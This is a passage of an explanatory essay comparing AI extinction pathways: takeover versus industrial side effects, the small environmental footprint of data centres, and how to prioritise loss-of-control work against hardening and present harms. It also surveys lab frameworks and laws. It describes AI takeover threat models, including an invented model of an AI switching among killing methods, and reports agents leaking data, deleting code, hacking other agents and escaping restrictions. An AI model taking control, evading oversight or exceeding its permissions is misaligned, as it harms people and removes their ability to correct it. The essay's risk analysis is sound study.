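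Both sides agree that sparing humanity would take only a small share of an AI's resources, and disagree about whether an AI would care about humans at all. Arnault refuses most strangers who ask for money, but many rich people do give small amounts to causes they care slightly about. Yudkowsky's comparison shows that the small share of resources needed isn't itself a reason for an AI to spare humanity, but it leaves open whether the AI would have another reason.

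Redwood Research also describes cases in which an AI's weak wish to protect people would not help. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to it, or it might never get around to such a minor priority. Several AIs might also be in an industrial race, where any that paused to protect people would lose a large share of the resources to its rivals.

That last case is close to the world Critch describes. A single ruler could wait a month and lose almost nothing, but a company that waited might go out of business. The objection that sparing people would require little sacrifice is therefore much stronger against Yudkowsky and Soares's version than against the one about competing companies. Public resistance could do a lot against companies that still depend on laws and customers, but very little against a superintelligence that had already won.

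### Did RAND rule this out?

Vermeer's claim in Scientific American that extinction couldn't happen by accident applied only to RAND's three scenarios, which did not include industrial expansion. The companies Critch and Tsimerman describe would not need to hide their activities, because buying farmland and building on it is legal.

Two of RAND's four requirements, concealment and the aim of causing extinction, therefore no longer apply. The machines would still need control of physical industry and the ability to run it without people, which no AI has yet.

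### How large is AI's footprint today?

Some critics connect AI's current electricity use, water use and emissions to the collapse of civilisation. Bird (2025), in *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, argues that data centres worsen an ecological crisis in which humanity has already crossed six of nine "planetary boundaries", proposed limits on safe damage to the Earth. Bird lists greenhouse gases, water use, electronic waste and mining among the harms, but doesn't say how large AI's share is.

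AI's environmental footprint is still small. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and projects about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. Steady growth between those two figures would put 2026 at about 550 terawatt-hours. Only part of this is for AI. The data scientist Alex de Vries-Gao estimated that AI alone caused 33 to 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025 and used 313 to 765 billion litres of water. That is at most about 0.2% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, and about 0.02% of the fresh water that people take from rivers, lakes and the ground.

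These amounts can matter a great deal to a dry town or an overloaded power grid, but they are far too small to threaten the human habitat. In 2026, the heat from all the world's data centres is about 0.0001 W/m² averaged over the planet. It would have to grow about 32,000-fold to match the heating from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Even if the agency's projected growth of about 15% a year never slowed, that would take around 75 years.

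Claims about local heating also need care. One paper reported that data centres warm the land around them. The blogger Andy Masley calculated that their exhaust heat could explain at most 3% of this effect. He thinks the buildings themselves are hot, but the land around them stays at the same temperature.

Present data centres are weak evidence for extinction for reasons besides their size. The side-effect argument is about an industry that no longer needs human workers or customers, but data centres still need people to maintain them and pay for their services. People also own them and can switch them off. Most of their effect on the climate comes from the fuels that generate their electricity, so cleaner power would reduce it without any change to the AI.

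Electricity use would also be a poor warning sign, because it would rise whether machines were serving people or replacing them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, separately from the shares of labour and capital, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Disputes over land, water and power could also provide evidence. If governments regularly put homes and farms ahead of data centres when supplies run short, that would count against the idea that people will let machines take the resources humans need to live.

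## Which pathways should be worked on first?

A less likely route to extinction may be the better one to work on first if it is easier to make safer. Suppose threat A has a 3% chance of causing extinction, and spending a billion dollars on it would cut that chance to 2.97%. Threat B has only a 0.5% chance, but the same money would cut it to 0.4%. Spending the money on B would lower the total risk by 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for A.

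*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) cites ISO 31000, an international standard that advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact, then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Under that rule, A would get six times as much money as B. The rule is a reasonable default when nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, but following it wastes money if that information is available.

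### Six criteria

Probability is one of six things worth knowing about a pathway before deciding how much to spend on it.

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Probability | The chance that the pathway starts |
| No survivors | The chance that it then kills everyone |
| Warning time | The time between the first clear signs and the point when people can no longer stop it |
| Tractability | How much extra effort would reduce the risk |
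| Neglectedness | How little work other people are already doing |
| Benefit without extinction | What the work would achieve if extinction never threatened |

The first two multiply to give the extinction risk that forecasters try to estimate. The other four concern what people can do about it.

Warning time affects when to act as well as how much to do. Making enough greenhouse gas to overheat the planet would take years and would show up in air samples, so people could delay some of the response. A disease that spreads before anyone has symptoms would give almost no warning, so the defences would have to exist already.

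Neglected problems are attractive because the first people to work on them can take the easiest opportunities. For example, a few researchers might learn a lot about keeping food trade going after a nuclear war. But a problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

Tractability is usually the hardest criterion to estimate. Saeri and colleagues came close to measuring it in a survey of 272 AI experts in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards, then assuming that they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

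The estimated chance of a catastrophe fell from 17% to 7% for competition between AI developers and from 22% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities. The reductions were about the same, so dangerous capabilities remained the more likely cause. Saeri and colleagues warn that differences in how far risks fell may not show which are easier to reduce, because a risk that starts high has more room to fall. The experts may also have imagined different safeguards.

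### An invented example: one AI, three methods

The criteria treat pathways as separate, but an intelligent attacker could switch from one to another. The model below uses invented numbers to show why this matters.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI takes control of the world and then tries to kill everyone. It has three possible methods, which would succeed with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and it picks the best one. The risk of extinction is:

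5% × 50% = 2.5%

If people block the best method, the AI switches to the second, and the risk falls to 5% × 30% = 1.5%. If they instead halve the chance of a takeover, the AI still has its best method, but the risk falls to 2.5% × 50% = 1.25%. Halving the chance of a takeover therefore reduces the risk more than blocking the best method does.

Blocking the second or third method alone doesn't reduce the risk, because the AI wasn't going to use it. This is a serious problem if people don't know which method is best. If they block one of the three at random, the risk falls by one percentage point a third of the time and otherwise stays the same.

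Halving the chance of a takeover reduces the risk more than blocking the first method does whenever the second method is more than half as likely to succeed as the first. Here it is 60% as likely. If the second method had only a 10% chance of success and the third had less, blocking the first would cut the risk to 0.5% and would be the better choice.

Cost could also reverse the result. If halving the chance of a takeover cost ten times as much as blocking the best method, blocking would reduce the risk eight times as much per dollar. The model doesn't account for an AI using several methods together, either. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly conclude, without numbers, that blocking an essential step can make one pathway safer, but that anyone estimating the overall risk must also examine the alternative routes.

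### The same methods as separate accidents

Now suppose that no AI takes control, but there are three unrelated hazards, such as a laboratory accident, an accidental war and an attack by a small group with AI's help. Each has a 5% chance of happening, and the chances that they would then kill everyone are 50%, 30% and 20%, as before. The risk that at least one of them causes extinction is 4.9%.

| What people do | Risk from one AI that can switch | Risk from three separate hazards |
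|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Block the deadliest | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Block the second | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Block the third | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Halve the chance of an AI takeover | 1.25% | 4.9% |

The totals can be compared only within each column, because the second column has three chances of disaster and the first has one. When the hazards are separate, every defence helps, even one against the least deadly hazard, but preventing an AI takeover doesn't.

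Human attackers would fall somewhere between the two columns. Unlike an accident, a group that fails to get a pathogen may try something else, but it has limited money and skills, and its second choice may be far less dangerous than its first.

### The case for working on loss of control first

Someone who thinks most of the extinction risk comes from an AI that could take over should usually work on preventing loss of control first. Success would protect people against every method such an AI might use to kill them, including any that nobody has thought of. It would also help prevent permanent disempowerment, which vaccines and food stores cannot do.

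Some of this work is possible before anyone knows how to give an AI reliably safe goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for a loss of control: an AI must have the necessary capabilities, it must tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Companies and governments already control the third condition, because they decide which critical systems an AI works with, what it can access and what it may do without asking.

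Somani and colleagues also recommend steps such as tracking computing resources, protecting whistleblowers, requiring incident reports and holding regular emergency exercises. They argue for preparing, but not for putting this work ahead of everything else.

The weakness of this position is tractability. Nobody could confirm that a real programme had halved the chance of a takeover, though it is easy to assume so in a risk calculation. Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to tell whether the worrying behaviour of today's AI models would lead to a loss of control. They also report no reliable way to judge when a model is dangerous enough for safeguards to become mandatory.

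A company that adopts safeguards may also fall behind competitors that don't, because safeguards can use computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

Loss of control may come with little warning, which is a reason to start work on it early. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of a loss of control. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's new model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A takeover would require other abilities too, but this is an important one, and seven months isn't long to design, test and agree on new controls.

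### The case for hardening the world first

Someone who worries more about accidents, wars and human attackers should give priority to defences against particular mechanisms. These defences work no matter who or what starts the disaster, and people can often measure whether they work. Four of them target mechanisms that RAND and others have studied, and these four differ on the six criteria.

Disease surveillance does well on most of these criteria. RAND could not rule out extinction through engineered pathogens, and a fast pandemic would leave little time to prepare. Surveillance would also help with natural outbreaks, which will keep happening even if nobody releases an engineered pathogen. But it only provides warning, so it needs to be combined with vaccines, clean air and protective equipment.

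Reducing the number of nuclear warheads and developing resilient foods could each save an enormous number of lives. Both would probably do less to prevent extinction, since some people would likely survive even a very large war.

Limits on potent greenhouse gases would help slow ordinary climate change, but they would probably do less against extinction than RAND's account implies.

Much of the case for hardening therefore concerns catastrophes that leave survivors. Hardening still deserves attention, because a disaster that kills a billion people is worth preventing even if humanity would recover. But someone who cares only about extinction should value most of these measures less than someone who wants to save lives would.

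An AI that could switch methods would weaken the case further, though perhaps less than in the invented model. In the model, defences affect only what happens after a takeover, but an AI might need the threat of a pandemic or a blackout to take control. If blocking the best method also lowered the chance of a takeover from 5% to 4%, the risk would fall to 4% × 30% = 1.2%, slightly lower than if people had halved the chance of a takeover.

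### The case for putting present harms first

A third position is that people should deal with the harm AI is already doing before they worry about extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that privacy violations, discriminatory outputs and deepfake fraud hurt people every day. People working on these problems can soon see whether fraud or wrongful decisions have become less common, whereas no one can check whether a programme to prevent extinction has worked.

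Jackson gives an economic argument for part of this position, although he doesn't say that work on extinction risks should wait. He expects frequent AI accidents that do damage well short of a catastrophe. He borrows the term "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Adding autonomous agents to such systems should produce more such failures.

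News reports have already described agents that leaked sensitive information, deleted companies' code and hacked other agents. Jackson also cites a 2026 survey of companies that use AI, in which nearly a quarter were making at least moderate use of agents but only a fifth had mature rules for them. Enough small accidents could cancel much of the benefit of AI, so being able to limit and recover from them would be valuable in many possible futures.

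Some of this work would also make extinction less likely. A company that learns to notice when an agent exceeds its permissions would need the same skill with a far more dangerous system. Vermeer argued in Scientific American that responsible ways of developing AI can reduce both extinction risk and lesser but more certain harms. But some worthwhile work, such as removing bias from hiring software, won't prevent a pandemic or keep AI out of nuclear command.

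The main objection to this position is that it postpones work on a very large danger. A 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths among people now alive, without counting future generations. Defenders can reply that nobody knows whether the chance is 0.1% or a thousand times smaller, and that a speculative number shouldn't override harm that people can see. That is a good reason not to abandon present victims because of a calculation, but a weaker reason to do nothing about the larger danger, since even an uncertain risk can justify modest precautions.

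### Does everyone need the same priority?

The three positions compete directly only when they require the same money, expertise or political attention. For example, an AI company can't reduce the world's stock of warheads, and a health ministry can't monitor the agents inside an AI company. Saeri and colleagues asked experts who was responsible for each risk, telling them to consider who could address it, who ought to, and whose failure to act would contribute to the harm. For nearly every risk, the experts gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI.

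It therefore makes sense for developers to concentrate on loss of control and misuse of their models, while health and defence ministries strengthen defences against disease and war. A foundation or legislature that could fund either kind of work should choose largely by how much of the risk comes from an AI that can switch methods.

### What do institutions put first?

The table shows what several influential documents from 2025 and 2026 prioritise, and how they treat ecological routes.

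| Document | Priorities | Ecological routes | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | None | No specific reason, but five general criteria |
| Anthropic's safety policy, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | None among its four thresholds | No specific reason; the policy covers the catastrophic risks the company considers most important |
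| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Eight risks, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and effects on jobs | Dropped environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition covered | A narrower focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities |
| Survey of 272 experts, June 2026 | Dangerous capabilities, competition, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, false information | "Environmental harm", with a 12% chance of catastrophe even after pragmatic safeguards | Continued use of energy and resources by data centres |

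None of these documents treats nuclear winter, deliberate heating or the loss of farmland to machines as a main category. MIT's survey, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest, but it defines environmental harm as damage from developing and running AI, such as the energy data centres use and the materials in their hardware. It also counts a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, even if nobody dies. The 12% therefore isn't a forecast of ecological collapse, and it gives little information about extinction.

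### The laboratories' criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains most clearly how a company chooses its priorities. OpenAI tracks an AI capability closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
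- The harm is new, in the sense that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI doesn't discuss ecological routes, but these criteria would exclude most of them. In 2021, a leader misled by false intelligence could already have started a nuclear war, and factories could already make potent greenhouse gases, so neither route is new. A slow loss of farmland to machine industry would be new, but no test of a single model could measure it.

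The criteria suit a company deciding which of its models need safeguards, since the company can reasonably focus on dangers its models add. They are less suitable for deciding what society should work on, because a risk doesn't become less important if it existed before 2021, and a test that measures only a model's abilities may miss dangers that come from how people use it.

OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats only as a research category, meaning the risk doesn't yet meet all five criteria. The category covers AI that helps someone build or obtain a nuclear or radiological weapon, but not AI that hurries a government into using weapons it already has, which is the more likely way for AI to cause a nuclear winter.

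Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two are for AI that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, one for known types and one for new ones. The third is for misaligned AI that people rely on heavily and give access to sensitive systems. The fourth is for AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

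A machine economy would need energy and robotics, so the fourth threshold comes closest to the industrial route. But Anthropic mentions these fields because rapid progress in them could threaten international security or shift the balance of power, and for now it tests only for automated AI research.

Both companies combine the first two positions by guarding against particular weapons and tracking abilities that could make many dangers worse at once. The two can overlap, as OpenAI's treatment of cyberattacks shows. A cyberattack is an unlikely way to kill everyone, but OpenAI warns that a model able to escape its restrictions could undermine the company's ability to manage all the other risks.

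These priorities may change. According to Constantin, OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 after its Astra model came close to the highest threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones might determine how fast AI advances.

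### What have lawmakers done?

US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). The bills covered subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI, so their number is very weak evidence of how seriously states take the risk of extinction.

California's SB 53 is one of the few AI laws that deal with catastrophic risk. It applies to a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A gradual loss of farmland or clean air wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't happen in a single incident.

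The laws' priorities resemble the companies' because lawmakers partly copied company policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the new rules in California and Europe. Agreement between the laws and company policies is therefore weak evidence that both have chosen the right risks.

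Experts disagree about how far the law should go. In a RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), 24 American experts assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures and weren't very optimistic about any of them. They thought the most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They thought the least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what.

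Saeri and colleagues, by contrast, argue that voluntary action isn't enough, because a developer that slows down bears the losses alone while everyone shares the benefit. The RAND panel answered a different question, which was whether measures were desirable and feasible in the United States. It thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, but such action could still be necessary.

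Romanosky and colleagues also collected the panel's answers in January and February 2025, before many of the recent state laws and before models such as Astra. The panel ranked ways of influencing AI developers, so its results can help someone choose between an audit and a disclosure programme, but not between working on AI developers and working on vaccines, food or nuclear weapons.
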